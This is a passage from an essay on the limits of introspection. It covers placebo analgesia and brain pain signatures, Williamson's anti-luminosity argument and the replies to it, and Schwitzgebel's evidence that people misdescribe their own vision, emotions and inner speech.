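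They measured effects in Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, to compare ratings and brain activity on one scale. The signature clearly responded to painful stimulation, rising by 2.30 compared with no pain. Placebos lowered people's pain ratings by 0.66, or about 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but lowered the signature by only 0.08. Even among the people whose ratings had fallen most, the signature fell by only 0.22.

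Two of the studies also used remifentanil, which allows a direct comparison:

| Treatment | Change in pain ratings (*g*) | Change in signature (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo, all 20 studies | −0.66 | −0.08 |
| Placebo, the two remifentanil studies | −0.79 | −0.11 |
| Remifentanil, the same two studies | −0.77 | −1.10 |

The drug and the placebo lowered people's ratings by almost the same amount, but the drug had ten times as much effect on the signature. In separate experiments, making a heat stimulus 0.4°C cooler lowered ratings about as much as a placebo does, but had five times the placebo's effect on the signature.

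People on placebos might really be in less pain, so the gap between the two effects doesn't prove that they are in as much pain as before and wrongly believe they are in less. Zunhammer and colleagues warn that the signature is not a complete model of pain, and that a treatment could change how pain feels without changing the signature. The way Wager and colleagues built the signature makes this quite likely. In their first study, people's pain differed mainly because the heat differed, so the signature is best at detecting pain that rises and falls with the heat. In a placebo study the heat stays the same. If the placebo relieves pain at some later stage in the brain, the signature could easily fail to detect this relief.

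Alternatively, people on placebos may have been in as much pain as before and known it. Zunhammer and colleagues judged that the pain ratings had a high risk of bias. Someone who has just heard that a cream works might rate his pain a few points lower to be agreeable. His report would then be inaccurate, but he would have no false belief about his pain.

### Newer results on expectation and pain

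The later *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data*, by Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues, covers the same number of people and studies but looks at the whole brain, where placebos caused small, widespread reductions in pain-related activity. *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes* reports a new experiment with 392 people, in which the placebo again lowered pain ratings but not the Neurologic Pain Signature. The placebo did lower a second brain measure, the Stimulus Intensity Independent Pain Signature, which reflects contributions to pain beyond the stimulus.

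*Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo* (Spisak, Hartmann and colleagues, July 2026) compares two ways of creating an expectation. In some studies, experimenters only told people that the treatment would work. In others, they also conditioned people by giving them an experience of relief, for example by secretly turning down the heat after applying the cream. Across 409 people in 16 studies, telling people about the treatment lowered pain ratings by an average of 9.2 points out of 100, and doing both lowered them by 12.2. Much of that difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and how much pain people reported without the placebo.

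People who reported more relief tended to show larger drops in activity in brain areas that process sensation. If placebos changed only what people *said*, we wouldn't expect activity in these areas to fall, so this is some evidence that people really feel less pain. It isn't strong evidence, because the correlations were weak (mostly below 0.2) and the data came from the studies that Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager had already used.

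Relief was also linked to a lower Neurologic Pain Signature, but this link was clear only in people who had been conditioned. Locke's man has only heard a story and smelled a hot poker, so he is more like the unconditioned people, for whom the link was weakest. Everyone in the placebo studies was also judging how much something hurt, while he is judging whether it feels hot or cold, so we can't use these studies to determine which he felt.

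### Calibrating the check

An independent check on the man's sensation has to measure the sensation itself, without relying on what he says at the time. A thermometer would show that the ice is cold, and a measure of his fear would show that he expects to be burned, but neither would show how the ice feels to him.

Researchers have to calibrate any such check against people's reports, as with the imagined scan of the woman with toothache. This is a worry, but it doesn't by itself make the check useless. People judged hot and cold by touch long before they had thermometers, yet we now rightly trust a thermometer over a hand that has just been in iced water.

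A harder problem is that people in pain nearly always believe they are in pain, so a brain pattern that predicts their ratings might reflect either the pain or the belief. To find out which, researchers would need cases in which someone has one without the other, but they couldn't recognise those cases without already having a way to tell pain and belief apart. This is less of a problem for thermometers, because heat has effects that anyone can observe, such as melting ice.

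The second pain signature illustrates the difficulty. Its designers built it to predict the part of people's pain ratings that the stimulus and the first signature don't explain. When a placebo lowers its response, people may be feeling less pain, or they may only believe they are. The drop may even reflect how they choose a rating.

The Neurologic Pain Signature is less open to this objection, since it fell when people were given remifentanil without knowing it and so had no reason to expect relief. But it follows the stimulus so closely that a critic can say it measures signals from the skin rather than the pain itself. Wager and colleagues accept that such a signature could never rule out pain with an unusual basis in the brain.

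Suppose researchers had a similar signature for cold, and it appeared in the blindfolded man's brain while he sincerely said he felt heat. Locke could say the man was misjudging a cold sensation. Jackson could answer, as he did about the brain scan, that the man really felt heat and the usual link between the signature and the sensation had broken down. Locke's explanation would be simpler if the signature had been right in a wide range of other cases, including ones where people had been misled about what was touching them. But researchers would have had to rely on reports to decide what the people in those cases felt.

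Doctors have wrongly overruled reports of pain before. *Introspection, Anton's Syndrome, and Human Echolocation* describes how they once mistook curare, a paralysing drug, for an anaesthetic. Patients protested that they had been fully conscious and in agony during surgery, but the doctors went on believing that the drug worked. Curare would have kept the patients still however much the surgery hurt, so their stillness was not good evidence that they felt nothing, even though it didn't depend on their word.

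## Warming up through a morning: the limits of fine discrimination

Locke's blindfolded man was terrified and had been lied to, but the British philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that a person can fail to know how she feels even when she is calm, undeceived and paying close attention. In chapter 4 of *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he imagines someone who wakes up freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she does nothing but consider whether she feels cold. Williamson concludes that at some point she feels cold and is in no position to know it.

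Williamson calls a condition *luminous* if, whenever you are in it, you are in a position to know that you are. You are in a position to know something if nothing stands in your way, so that you know it once you have done what you can to settle the question. Having hands is not luminous because, as Berker points out in *Luminosity Regained*, someone blind and paralysed might have hands and be unable to tell. Feeling cold seems much more likely to be luminous, and Williamson chose it because he thought it as good a candidate as any.

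### Six hours in one-second steps

Williamson divides the morning into milliseconds, but seconds are easier to follow. There are 21,600 of them between 6 a.m. and noon. The woman warms up so gradually that she notices no change from one second to the next. Now take four claims:

- **Start**: at second 0, she feels cold.
- **End**: at second 21,600, she does not feel cold.
- **Luminosity**: at every second, if she feels cold, she knows that she feels cold. (She is already doing all she can to decide, so if she is in a position to know, she knows.)
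- **Margin**: if she knows at one second that she feels cold, then she feels cold at the next second too.

They cannot all be true:

1. At second 0 she feels cold, by Start.
2. So at second 0 she knows that she feels cold, by Luminosity.
3. So at second 1 she feels cold, by Margin.
4. So at second 1 she knows that she feels cold, by Luminosity.
5. So at second 2 she feels cold, by Margin.

After 21,600 rounds of this she feels cold at noon, which contradicts End.

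Start and End are true by stipulation, so either Luminosity or Margin must be false, and Williamson rejects Luminosity. Suppose she last feels cold at second 4,320, exactly 7:12, and no longer feels cold one second later. By Margin, she does not know at 7:12 that she feels cold, even though she does feel cold. One such second is enough to refute Luminosity, because a luminous condition allows no exceptions.

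The same reasoning applies to an agonising pain that slowly fades to nothing, and to almost any other state that a person can leave by tiny steps. Williamson exempts only trivial conditions, such as existing.

### Safe beliefs

Williamson defends Margin by arguing that knowledge requires a *safe* belief, one that you could not easily have held falsely. In an example from Srinivasan's *Are We Luminous?* (2013), a man looks through his window and correctly believes that it is raining, but a prankster has put up a screen outside that shows a film of rain. The man doesn't know that it is raining, because he would still have believed it if the rain had just stopped.

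Williamson thinks the woman is in a similar position at 7:12. If she believes that she feels cold, she is right. But a second later she will feel almost exactly the same, and she could easily believe it then too, when it is no longer true.

The argument therefore challenges self-intimation, not infallibility, since she need not have a single false belief all morning. It also avoids the problems with the absent-minded driver example, because she is attending to her feelings the whole time, so nobody can say that she was distracted or that she knew and then forgot.

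But she has not exactly overlooked her feeling either, since at 7:12 she may well believe, truly, that she feels cold. So the argument counts only against the stronger version of self-intimation, which requires her to know that she feels cold and not just believe it. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, calls a state *bright* if, whenever you are in it, you are in a position to believe that you are, and feeling cold could be bright in this sense without being luminous.

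The woman's belief may even be justified. Berker observes that the same argument doesn't work for justified belief, because people can have good reasons for believing something false. He might be justified, for example, in believing that a book is on his desk at home when a burglar has just taken it. So Williamson's argument doesn't count against Roderick Chisholm's thesis, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection*, that anyone in a conscious state who reflects on whether she is in it will form a *justified* belief that she is.

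### Could the belief end with the feeling?

Safety by itself doesn't establish Margin. It rules out false beliefs in similar situations, but the woman may stop believing that she feels cold at the same second she stops feeling cold. She would then have no false belief at second 4,321 to make her earlier belief unsafe.

One might try to close the gap by adding that if she believes at one second that she feels cold, she also believes it at the next. Berker replies that this can't be right, because after 21,600 steps she would believe at noon that she felt cold when she felt hot. The added premise makes the same mistake as the claim, in the old puzzle, that taking away one grain of sand never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap.

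The belief that one feels cold could end at the same moment as the feeling if both were the same brain state. Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, imagines a Mr Davis for whom this is true, so he never believes he feels cold when he does not.

Weatherson thinks this belief is safe in the sense that matters, which he explains with an example from arithmetic. Mr Davis guesses, correctly, that 193 plus 245 is 438. *What* he believes could not have been false, yet he doesn't know it, because he was guessing. Weatherson's explanation is that the part of Mr Davis's brain that holds this belief could easily have held the belief that the answer was 338, since he is bad at carrying hundreds. So we should ask whether the belief itself could easily have been false, and Weatherson thinks Mr Davis's belief about feeling cold could not easily have been.

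The belief and the feeling need not be the same brain state. Weatherson says a belief of the form "I feel *thus*" would also work, provided the feeling is part of the belief. This is very close to the judgement that Gertler protects, and the protection is just as narrow. Mr Davis can also form ordinary judgements about how he feels, by something like inner perception, and near the boundary these may not be knowledge. Weatherson thinks it is a wide open question whether the rest of us are like Mr Davis, and he accepts that we might have no luminous states at all.

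Berker relies on the weaker assumption that someone who has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold will believe she feels cold only if she does. This is infallibility restricted to people who are being careful. If it is true, the woman cannot falsely believe that she feels cold at second 4,321 or in any similar situation. So although infallibility does not entail self-intimation, it would protect self-intimation from this version of Williamson's argument.

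Berker contrasts her feelings with the weather. Suppose she were judging by feel whether the temperature outside was below some figure. If her belief ended exactly when the air reached that figure, that would be a fluke, because she could easily have gone on believing it. On the inner-sense model, a perfect match between her belief and her own feeling would be just as much of a fluke, but on the constitutive view it would not be luck. Berker complains that Williamson has to assume there is no constitutive tie between feelings and beliefs about them, when people who think feelings are luminous usually think so because they believe in one. Armstrong would have gladly accepted Margin, but he had already rejected self-intimation.

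Berker does not prove that the tie exists. His main support is a thought experiment of Ernest Sosa's about a man whose beliefs bear no relation to his experience, and who believes, for instance, that he has a splitting headache when his head doesn't hurt at all. Berker thinks that no such being is possible. Even if he is right, this shows only that a person's beliefs about his feelings can't be entirely unrelated to them. As Berker admits, it is a separate claim that a careful person's beliefs must match his feelings in a borderline case. He needs that stronger claim, because a tie that allowed a mismatch of even one second at 7:12 would not help him.

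### What could easily have happened

Srinivasan defends Williamson against both replies. She first points out that safety depends on what *could* easily have happened as well as on what does. Even if the woman's belief ends exactly when her feeling does on this morning, there is a very similar possible morning on which she feels just as she does at second 4,321 and still believes that she feels cold. That possibility makes her belief at 7:12 unsafe.

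Her reason is that people who believe something in one situation tend to believe the same thing in very similar ones. If you look at a jar of 1,000 marbles and think it contains a lot of them, you will tend to think the same about a jar of 999. To resist her argument, a defender of luminosity would have to say that the woman has no tendency at all to believe she feels cold in the first second after she stops feeling cold.

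Berker had objected to a similar idea on the grounds that applying it repeatedly leads to a possible person who feels as if she were at the centre of the sun but believes that she feels cold. Srinivasan doesn't find such a person so hard to imagine. The person might, for example, be the victim of prolonged psychological priming, and would be nothing like the woman on an ordinary morning.

Srinivasan describes her premise about our dispositions as empirical, but it may be hard to test. Researchers could warm the same woman in the same way on fifty mornings and record when she stopped saying that she felt cold. The times would almost certainly vary, but Berker could say that her *feeling* had ended at different times and that she had been right on every occasion. The researchers would control the temperature of the room but not how cold she felt, which is much the same difficulty as with the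 very cold rod and the red cue.

### Almost believing something untrue

Srinivasan accepts that this defence fails if a careful person can't be wrong about feeling cold. She therefore gives another, based on degrees of confidence, which Williamson had also suggested. It uses a stricter standard of safety, under which you know something only if there is no very similar situation in which it is false and you are almost as confident of it.

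Berker illustrates this by measuring feelings of cold in imaginary units called "freezons", from 50 at dawn to −50 at noon. He supposes that the woman's confidence that she feels cold rises and falls exactly with them. To assign times to these changes, we can assume that both fall at a steady rate, that she feels cold at 30 freezons or more, and that she counts as believing she feels cold when she is at least 80% confident.

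| Time | Freezons | Confidence that she feels cold | Feels cold? | Believes it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00:00 | 50 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| 7:12:00 | 30 | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| 7:12:01 | 29.995 | 79.995% | No | No |
| 12:00:00 | −50 | 0% | No | No |

Her belief and her feeling end together, as the constitutive view requires. But at 7:12:01 she is still 79.995% confident that she feels cold, when she no longer does. So by the stricter standard, she did not know a second earlier that she felt cold.

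Berker thinks this only shows that the standard is too strict. The woman's confidence follows her feeling perfectly, so it is hard to see how she could be more reliable. We would rely on a warning light that turned red when a room got too hot, even if the colour took a moment to change. To meet Williamson's standard all morning, her confidence would have to drop sharply at the exact moment she stopped feeling cold, and physical systems rarely change that abruptly.

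Srinivasan denies that the woman is perfectly reliable, comparing her to Henry, who watches glasses fill with water and whose confidence that a glass is at least half full rises evenly with the water level. When the glass is a fifth full, anyone can see that it isn't half full, yet Henry is still 20% confident that it is. Srinivasan also argues that confidence just short of belief can affect what people do. Someone who is 79% confident of something has some tendency to act on it, and if several of her decisions depended on it, she would probably act on it in some of them.

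In another of Srinivasan's examples, Mirra sees two rows of what look like barns. The front row is real and the back row is fake. She is 70% confident that the front row is made up of barns, which is just enough for her to believe it, and 69% confident about the back row. Srinivasan finds it odd to say that Mirra *knows* the front row is real. It does sound odd, but 70% confidence seems too little for knowledge even if there were no fake barns nearby. The point about acting on near-beliefs is more persuasive because it explains why misplaced confidence matters.

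She has a good answer to Berker's worry that such a strict standard leads to scepticism. For much of the time before 7:12, the woman still knows that she feels cold. She lacks this knowledge only just before 7:12, and for how long depends on how alike two situations have to be to count as very similar.

Srinivasan allows her opponents one way to avoid the argument. Some constitutive theorists hold that knowing one's own mind, unlike seeing a barn, is not an achievement and so doesn't have to meet any standard of reliability. She doesn't try to refute them. She thinks that in one sense Williamson has nothing to say to them, but that in another they have already conceded his main point, because what they call self-knowledge is so unlike other knowledge. This seems fair. The argument is strong against anyone who thinks we know our feelings in the way we know about barns and weather, but much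 weaker against others.

In *Anti-luminosity*, Murali Ramachandran thinks that Williamson's argument fails but that a bolder claim, that one always knows *whether* one feels cold, can be refuted simply. The bolder claim does look vulnerable. If feeling cold has a sharp boundary, the woman would have to go in a single second from knowing that she feels cold to knowing that she doesn't, without noticing any change.

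De Rizzo asks whether *belief* is luminous. He argues that Srinivasan's appeal to degrees of confidence helps her opponents, because believing something plausibly consists in having enough confidence in it. Combined with certain views about how we form beliefs about our own beliefs, this makes the constitutive reply available again. But nobody thinks that feeling cold consists in being confident of something, so his reply does not obviously help with sensations.

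### Two lines and a speckled hen

A. J. Ayer had already used a problem of fine discrimination against infallibility in *The Problem of Knowledge* (1956). Suppose someone shows you two lines of nearly the same length and asks whether either looks longer to you. You might well be unsure. Ayer argued that if you can be unsure about this, you can presumably also be wrong about your own experience, judging that one line looks longer to you when it doesn't.

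Jackson replied that the way the two lines look may be indeterminate, whereas Ayer had assumed that either one looks longer or they look equal. Jackson's example was a speckled hen. The hen clearly looks as if it has more than ten speckles, but for some larger number, you can't say whether it looks as if it has more speckles than that or fewer. The obvious explanation, he thought, is that the hen doesn't look as if it has any definite number of speckles, so there is no fact about your experience that you are failing to notice.

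This explains well why people hesitate, but it works less well for someone who firmly judges that the left-hand line looks longer. If the appearance is indeterminate, it isn't true that the left-hand line looks longer, so her belief isn't true. But Jackson's thesis requires it to be true. He would have to say that she is only guessing, or that making up her mind has changed how the lines look to her.

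Jackson's answer to Ayer doesn't work against Williamson's argument. Ayer's argument depends on a single doubtful case, and Jackson can deal with it by denying that there is a fact about that case. Someone might likewise say that between 7:00 and 7:30 there is no fact about whether the woman feels cold, and so nothing for her to miss. But Williamson's argument concerns the last moment at which she *definitely* feels cold, just before any indeterminate period begins. There is a fact about how she feels at that moment, and the question is whether she can know it when it will no longer be true a moment later.

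The answer then depends on whether safety rules out only nearby beliefs that are *false*, or also nearby beliefs that are neither true nor false. Jonathan Vogel prefers the first, more lenient rule. Srinivasan describes Vogel's example of a baseball umpire who is right about every clear pitch but occasionally calls "ball" on one that is too close to call even on replay. Vogel thinks the umpire knows in all the clear cases. On this view, the woman could know, right up to the edge of the indeterminate period, that she feels cold. Srinivasan thinks the umpire doesn't always know.

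She supports the stricter rule with another of Vogel's own examples. An urn contains some perfectly red chips and some borderline red ones. Someone draws a chip, and before seeing it you believe that it is red. It happens to be perfectly red. Even Vogel agrees that you didn't know it was red, although a borderline chip would have made your belief indeterminate rather than false.

Srinivasan also says that Williamson's argument doesn't depend on vagueness. Even if we give the condition a sharp boundary, such as 30 freezons, the woman can't know that she has reached it when she is exactly on the line. A defender of luminosity might answer that the claim was only about knowing by introspection whether she feels *cold*, in the ordinary, imprecise sense, and not whether she feels at least 30 freezons of cold. But the defender then has to explain how she could know that she feels cold right up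 to the point where it stops being definitely true, when she can't feel any difference between that moment and the next.

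## The edge of vision and inner speech: confident descriptions of ordinary experience

Each person in the earlier examples had some excuse for being wrong. The driver wasn't paying attention, the blindfolded man was terrified, and the woman warming up through the morning faced a distinction too fine for anyone to draw. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people also make gross mistakes without any such excuse, while sitting quietly and thinking carefully about basic features of their current experience, such as how much of what they see looks clear.

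Schwitzgebel complains that critics of infallibility have been too meek, and he lists Armstrong's 1963 paper as an example. The errors they describe are mostly momentary, concern fine detail, or depend on an imagined brain surgeon. He thinks a full life and a science of the mind both require introspection, but that most people do it badly. They either reach a false answer or fail to reach one, a difference he considers fairly superficial because a cautious enough person can always avoid error by declining to answer.

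### How much of what you see is clear?

If you ask a woman looking at her desk how much of it she sees clearly at any one moment, she will probably say a fairly wide area, perhaps a square foot. Most of the people Schwitzgebel has asked give a similar answer, and he thinks they are wrong. We can make out shape and colour precisely only in the central one or two degrees of vision, an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. According to *Resolution limit of the eye*, the finest detail people can resolve at 10 degrees from the centre is 2.3 times coarser than at the centre for light-and-dark patterns, and nearly five times coarser for colour patterns.

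Daniel Dennett suggested a way to discover this with a pack of cards:

1. Draw a card without looking at it.
2. Fix your eyes on a point straight ahead and hold the card at arm's length, just outside your field of view.
3. Without moving your eyes, bring the card slowly towards the centre until you can tell its colour, then its suit, then its value.

Most people are astonished by how close to the centre of their vision they have to bring a playing card before they can identify it. They may be unable to tell a jack from a queen even when the card is almost in the centre.

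Schwitzgebel admits that the card test alone measures eyesight, not experience. Our knowledge of a scene might fill in details that our eyes don't supply. *What is visible across the visual field?*, which uses a mathematical model of vision, also warns that lower sensitivity in peripheral vision doesn't mean it can't represent colour or sharpness as central vision does. So a woman who fails the card test was wrong about what she could recognise, but her whole desk may still look clear to her.

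He therefore adds an exercise about experience, in which readers let their eyes wander over a book's cover and attend to how the parts they are *not* looking at directly appear to them. Most people who try exercises like this eventually conclude that clarity drops off within a few degrees of the centre, and that they were wrong to say otherwise. He suspects that they first looked straight at one thing after another, such as a stapler, a pen and some wood grain, found each one clear, and concluded that all of them were clear at once. A child makes the same mistake in thinking that the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever the child opens the door.

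Perhaps he talked them into their second answer. He hopes he hasn't browbeaten anyone, but points out that his argument would survive if he had. If their first answer was right, they have come to believe something false about their own experience while calm and attentive. Either way, one of their answers was wrong. But the argument assumes that the two answers conflict, that people reached both by introspection, and that their experience didn't change in between.

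Ramm (2016), in *Dimensions of Reliability in Phenomenal Judgment*, questions the first assumption. Our eyes jump a few times a second, and the visual system combines the glimpses into one scene. When someone whirls a flaming stick, we see a circle of fire even though the flame is only ever at one point, and nobody thinks we are mistaken about how it looks. Similarly, the woman at the desk may be right both that a wide area looks clear as she glances around and that very little looks clear when she holds her gaze still.

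This reply doesn't quite cover the book exercise, in which the eyes keep moving. It also works only if she didn't mean what she said about "any one moment". If she did mean a single instant, she probably had a false belief about her present experience. But many people have never distinguished an instant of seeing from a second or two of looking around, so it is hard to say which their answers were about. A fair test would have to explain the difference before asking the question.

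The third assumption can also be doubted, since introspecting might change the experience. The woman's clear area could have been wide when she first thought about it and narrow after the exercise. Schwitzgebel replies that she would then have been right both times but have failed to notice an enormous change in her own vision. That failure would be an omission, so the suggestion saves infallibility only by giving up self-intimation.

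### Taking the colour away

In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) removed the colour from the edges of people's vision as they looked around. The 160 participants wore virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes, and each saw five 20-second scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal or people dancing in the street. Their only task was to explore each scene as they would in real life.

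The fifth scene began in full colour. After seven seconds, the colour started to drain from everything except a circle around the point where the person was looking. Five seconds later everything outside the circle was grey, and it stayed grey for the last eight seconds. The circle moved with the person's eyes. Each person saw one of four sizes of circle:

| Radius of the coloured circle | People | Share who did not notice |
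|---|---|---|
| 10° | 40 | 30% |
| 17.5° | 40 | 50% |
| 25° | 40 | 65% |
| 32.5° | 40 | 83% |

The smallest circle covers less than 5% of the visual field, so nearly a third of the people who saw it did not notice that almost everything in view had lost its colour.

Afterwards, the experimenters began by asking whether anything had been strange about the last scene and ended by asking about the colours. Cohen and colleagues counted people as unaware only if they answered no every time and then, after seeing what had happened, confirmed that they had missed it. When the experimenters switched the grey on and off for them, all the participants were astonished and could see it easily, so their eyes were capable of detecting it.

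In a second experiment, 20 people who knew about the trick watched for the colour to disappear and pressed a button when it did. On average, they could no longer detect the loss reliably once the radius of the coloured circle exceeded about 37.5°. Attention made a large difference, but a circle of that size still takes up less than a third of what we see in everyday life.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that our sense of a richly colourful visual world is largely incorrect. Their results allow for that but don't establish it. Consider someone who missed the grey around the smallest circle. There are several ways to describe her last eight seconds:

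- The edges looked grey to her and she didn't notice.
- The edges went on looking colourful, because her brain filled in the colour.
- The edges had never looked colourful, so nothing in her experience changed.

Only the first description involves an omission. In the second, she missed a change in the display but her experience stayed the same. In the third, she has a false belief if she thinks she sees colour all the way to the edge of her vision. The experimenters asked about the scene, not about how its edges had looked to her, so we can't tell from her answers which description is right.

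She may also have noticed the grey and forgotten it. Cohen and colleagues accept that it may be logically impossible to rule this out when people are questioned afterwards. They would be surprised if people could see the colour drain from over 95% of their visual world and immediately forget it. Such forgetting does seem less likely than a driver forgetting a dull stretch of road.

*Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, a small follow-up by Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), looked at the role of memory. Twelve people studied five scenes in virtual reality. Before a final turn of the head towards a scene without peripheral colour, six of them saw a familiar neighbouring view and six saw plain grey. Two of the six who saw the familiar view noticed the missing colour, and none of the others did. The researchers suggest that memory helps to create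 the impression of a colourful world, but also tells us what to expect, so we notice when the expectation fails. This second role would explain why the familiar view did not make people less likely to notice the missing colour, as it might have if memory simply filled the colour in. With so few participants, it would be unwise to build much on the result. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, a review, leaves open which features memory can restore to a scene.

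People may know more about a particular glimpse than about their vision in general. Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, asked people to judge how varied the colours were in parts of the periphery to which they were paying little attention. They did badly, but their reported confidence showed that they were well aware of it. Someone may confidently say that her visual world is colourful to the edges and yet, when asked about one patch of colour off to the side, sensibly say that she isn't sure.

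### "It would just pop out"

People also overestimate how well they would notice changes. In *change blindness* experiments, viewers miss large changes to a scene if something briefly interrupts their view. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) describes how Levin and colleagues (2000) asked people to predict how well they would detect such changes. They expected to be 83% accurate on changes that only 11% of people in the original experiments had detected. They were still overconfident when asked to imagine more than an hour passing between the two views. In another study, fewer than 15% mentioned memory when they explained their predictions, and some said the changes would "just pop out".

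Beck and colleagues' first experiment used photographs of rooms containing between 4 and 11 objects. A photograph appeared for two seconds, the screen went white for a fifth of a second, and then the same room appeared with one object replaced. Some participants knew that something would change. Others were looking for a pair of glasses and learned only afterwards that they should have spotted a change. The second group missed more changes, especially in crowded rooms. Separate groups saw the same photographs with the change pointed out, and predicted whether they would have caught it. They expected to do equally well whether or not they were looking for a change, and however many objects the room contained. A second experiment emphasised the difference between the two tasks, and people's predictions became less inaccurate.

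These mistakes matter outside the laboratory. Beck and colleagues imagine a witness who glances up from a magazine in a waiting room while a man walks past a purse on a chair. If she thinks she would have noticed the purse disappear, she may testify that he can't have taken it. She is wrong about how her attention and memory work, much as she might be wrong about how fast she can run, but she hasn't misdescribed anything that was going on in her mind.

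Peels (2016), in *The empirical case against introspection*, makes this kind of objection to several lines of research cited against introspection, including the work on change blindness. He argues that the experiments either don't concern introspection or don't show that it is unreliable. On his account, an introspective belief must be about one's present or immediately past self. A prediction about what one would notice is not, so he seems clearly right about the 83%.

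He has more trouble with an experiment of Anthony Marcel's, in which people reported whether they felt that a light had just come on by blinking, pressing a button or speaking. In the later trials, they blinked yes 78% of the time when the light had come on and 30% of the time when it hadn't. When they answered aloud, the figures were 58% and 40%. People often reported with a blink that they were aware of the light while reporting with a finger that they weren't. Both reports were about the present moment, and at least one appears to have been wrong.

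Peels first replies that the light was faint or very brief, and that any way of forming beliefs fails if the conditions are difficult enough. He also suggests that the way people report may affect what they experience, so someone who is ready to blink may actually see the light better. This second reply doesn't easily explain the contradictory answers, because the person would have to be aware and unaware of the light at the same time. Marcel thought that this reading of his results cast doubt on the idea of a single unified consciousness. A simpler explanation is that some of the blinks weren't reports, since people naturally blink when the light changes. Peels's first reply is convincing as a defence of introspection in good conditions. Schwitzgebel had those conditions in mind, so the experiment shows mistakes about present experience but not the kind his argument needs.

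### Anger over the dishes

Schwitzgebel asks his readers a series of questions about emotion. Do you always feel joy when you are joyful? Is the feeling in your head or your chest, and does it have some core that is the same every time? Is the feeling of anger anything more than the feeling of your body being worked up? Most of us can't answer these questions nearly as confidently as we can say how many wheels a car has. Schwitzgebel argues that they would be easy if we knew our experience as well as Descartes thought.

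They are mostly questions about emotion in general, and a person could be bad at generalising about her anger without being wrong about it on any one occasion, just as I can recognise my friends' faces without being able to say what their noses have in common. So he also describes a single occasion, on which his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely considers it, finds no anger, and says so. He is wrong, as he says he usually is in such cases, because his wife reads his face better than he introspects.

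This is an omission, like that of the man who shouts that he isn't angry, but the husband has stopped to look. Ramm thinks the husband may not have looked long enough, since an angry man has a motive to reject the accusation, and someone who is repressing an emotion may attend to it only briefly. But Ramm also suggests that the husband might not have been wrong at all. The anger may not have been conscious, or it may have been only a tendency to get angry. Or he may have started to feel angry when his wife suggested that he was, and then wrongly remembered having felt that way all along.

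Schwitzgebel doesn't see why every mistake about emotion must be a mistake about something unfelt. That is fair, but his example can't show that his own mistake was about something felt. His face is an independent check on whether he was angry, and he may well have been angry without noticing. But it is a much poorer check on whether he had an angry *feeling* to notice, and his thesis is about feelings.

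### Seventeen votes to eight

In 2002, professional philosophers of mind at a summer seminar in Santa Cruz, California, spent a week discussing the experience of thinking. When people think about where they left their keys, they may picture the kitchen table or silently say "that's where they are", and they may feel confident. The main question was whether there is an experience of the thinking itself, in addition to the pictures, words and feelings. At the end of the week, 17 said there was and 8 said there wasn't. As Schwitzgebel remembers it, only he and one other participant said they didn't know.

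The dispute is much older than the seminar. Locke, Berkeley and Hume seem to have held that conscious thought always consists of images, and the psychologist E. B. Titchener agreed. A group of psychologists in Würzburg argued instead that some conscious thought is "imageless".

If people are broadly alike, one side is badly wrong. Either the eight had a whole class of experiences all week without finding them, or the seventeen believed in experiences they had never had. The first would be an omission and the second a false belief, but we can't tell from the vote which occurred.

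Some people may have experiences of thinking that others lack, but Schwitzgebel finds this hard to believe, because bodies vary only within limits. Some feet are bony and some are fat, but all have skin on the outside. If people's experience differed as much as their descriptions do, we should expect some sign of it in their brains, their eyesight or their behaviour, and he says we don't find one. His presumption that people are alike is reasonable, but it would be stronger if we knew what sign to look for, since experiences of thinking might make very little difference to what anyone does.

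Schwitzgebel accepts that one smaller disagreement among the eight philosophers may have been about words. Some said that there was no experience of thought and others that it consisted only of images, so they may have differed only over whether having an image counts as thinking. He doesn't think the main dispute was verbal. He invites readers to think of the Prince of Wales, set aside any picture or words that come to mind, and ask whether anything else was there. He finds that the answer isn't obvious, and he doesn't think vocabulary is what makes the question difficult.

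The vote was about a general theory, but the theory also applies to the present moment. Anyone who denies that there is ever an experience of thinking, apart from images and feelings, must deny that she is having one now. If she looks for such an experience and wrongly reports that there is none, she is mistaken about her present experience. However, philosophers who come to such a seminar often have theories to defend, so some may have voted based on an argument rather than on what they observed.

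### Talking to oneself

Schwitzgebel becomes less sure about his silent speech as he looks more closely at it, and writes, "I almost despair." He has this trouble even though silent speech looks like a safer case, where it is hard to see how I could be wrong that I said "time for lunch" to myself. He leans towards thinking that there are thoughts without images, so he sometimes can't tell whether a thought came to him in words. He also can't tell whether inner speech normally includes a faint sense of moving the mouth and throat as well as a sound, or whether speaking inwardly feels any different from hearing inwardly.

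The first of these doubts is the most important for anyone who wants to know how common inner speech is. If people can't tell a thought in words from a thought without words, they can't count how often they talk to themselves. The other doubts are about what inner speech consists of, and people could be very bad at describing this and still count correctly.

Most people have never counted how often they talk to themselves, so a man who says on a questionnaire that he does it all day is generalising from the moments he happens to remember. He is more likely to remember talking to himself if he was doing it when he read the question. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt tries to avoid this with random sampling and careful interviews, as in the beeper study of people's feet in their shoes. If the samples showed that the man seldom talks to himself, he would have been wrong about his habits. But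 his reports about particular moments might all be true, and we would be relying on them to correct him.

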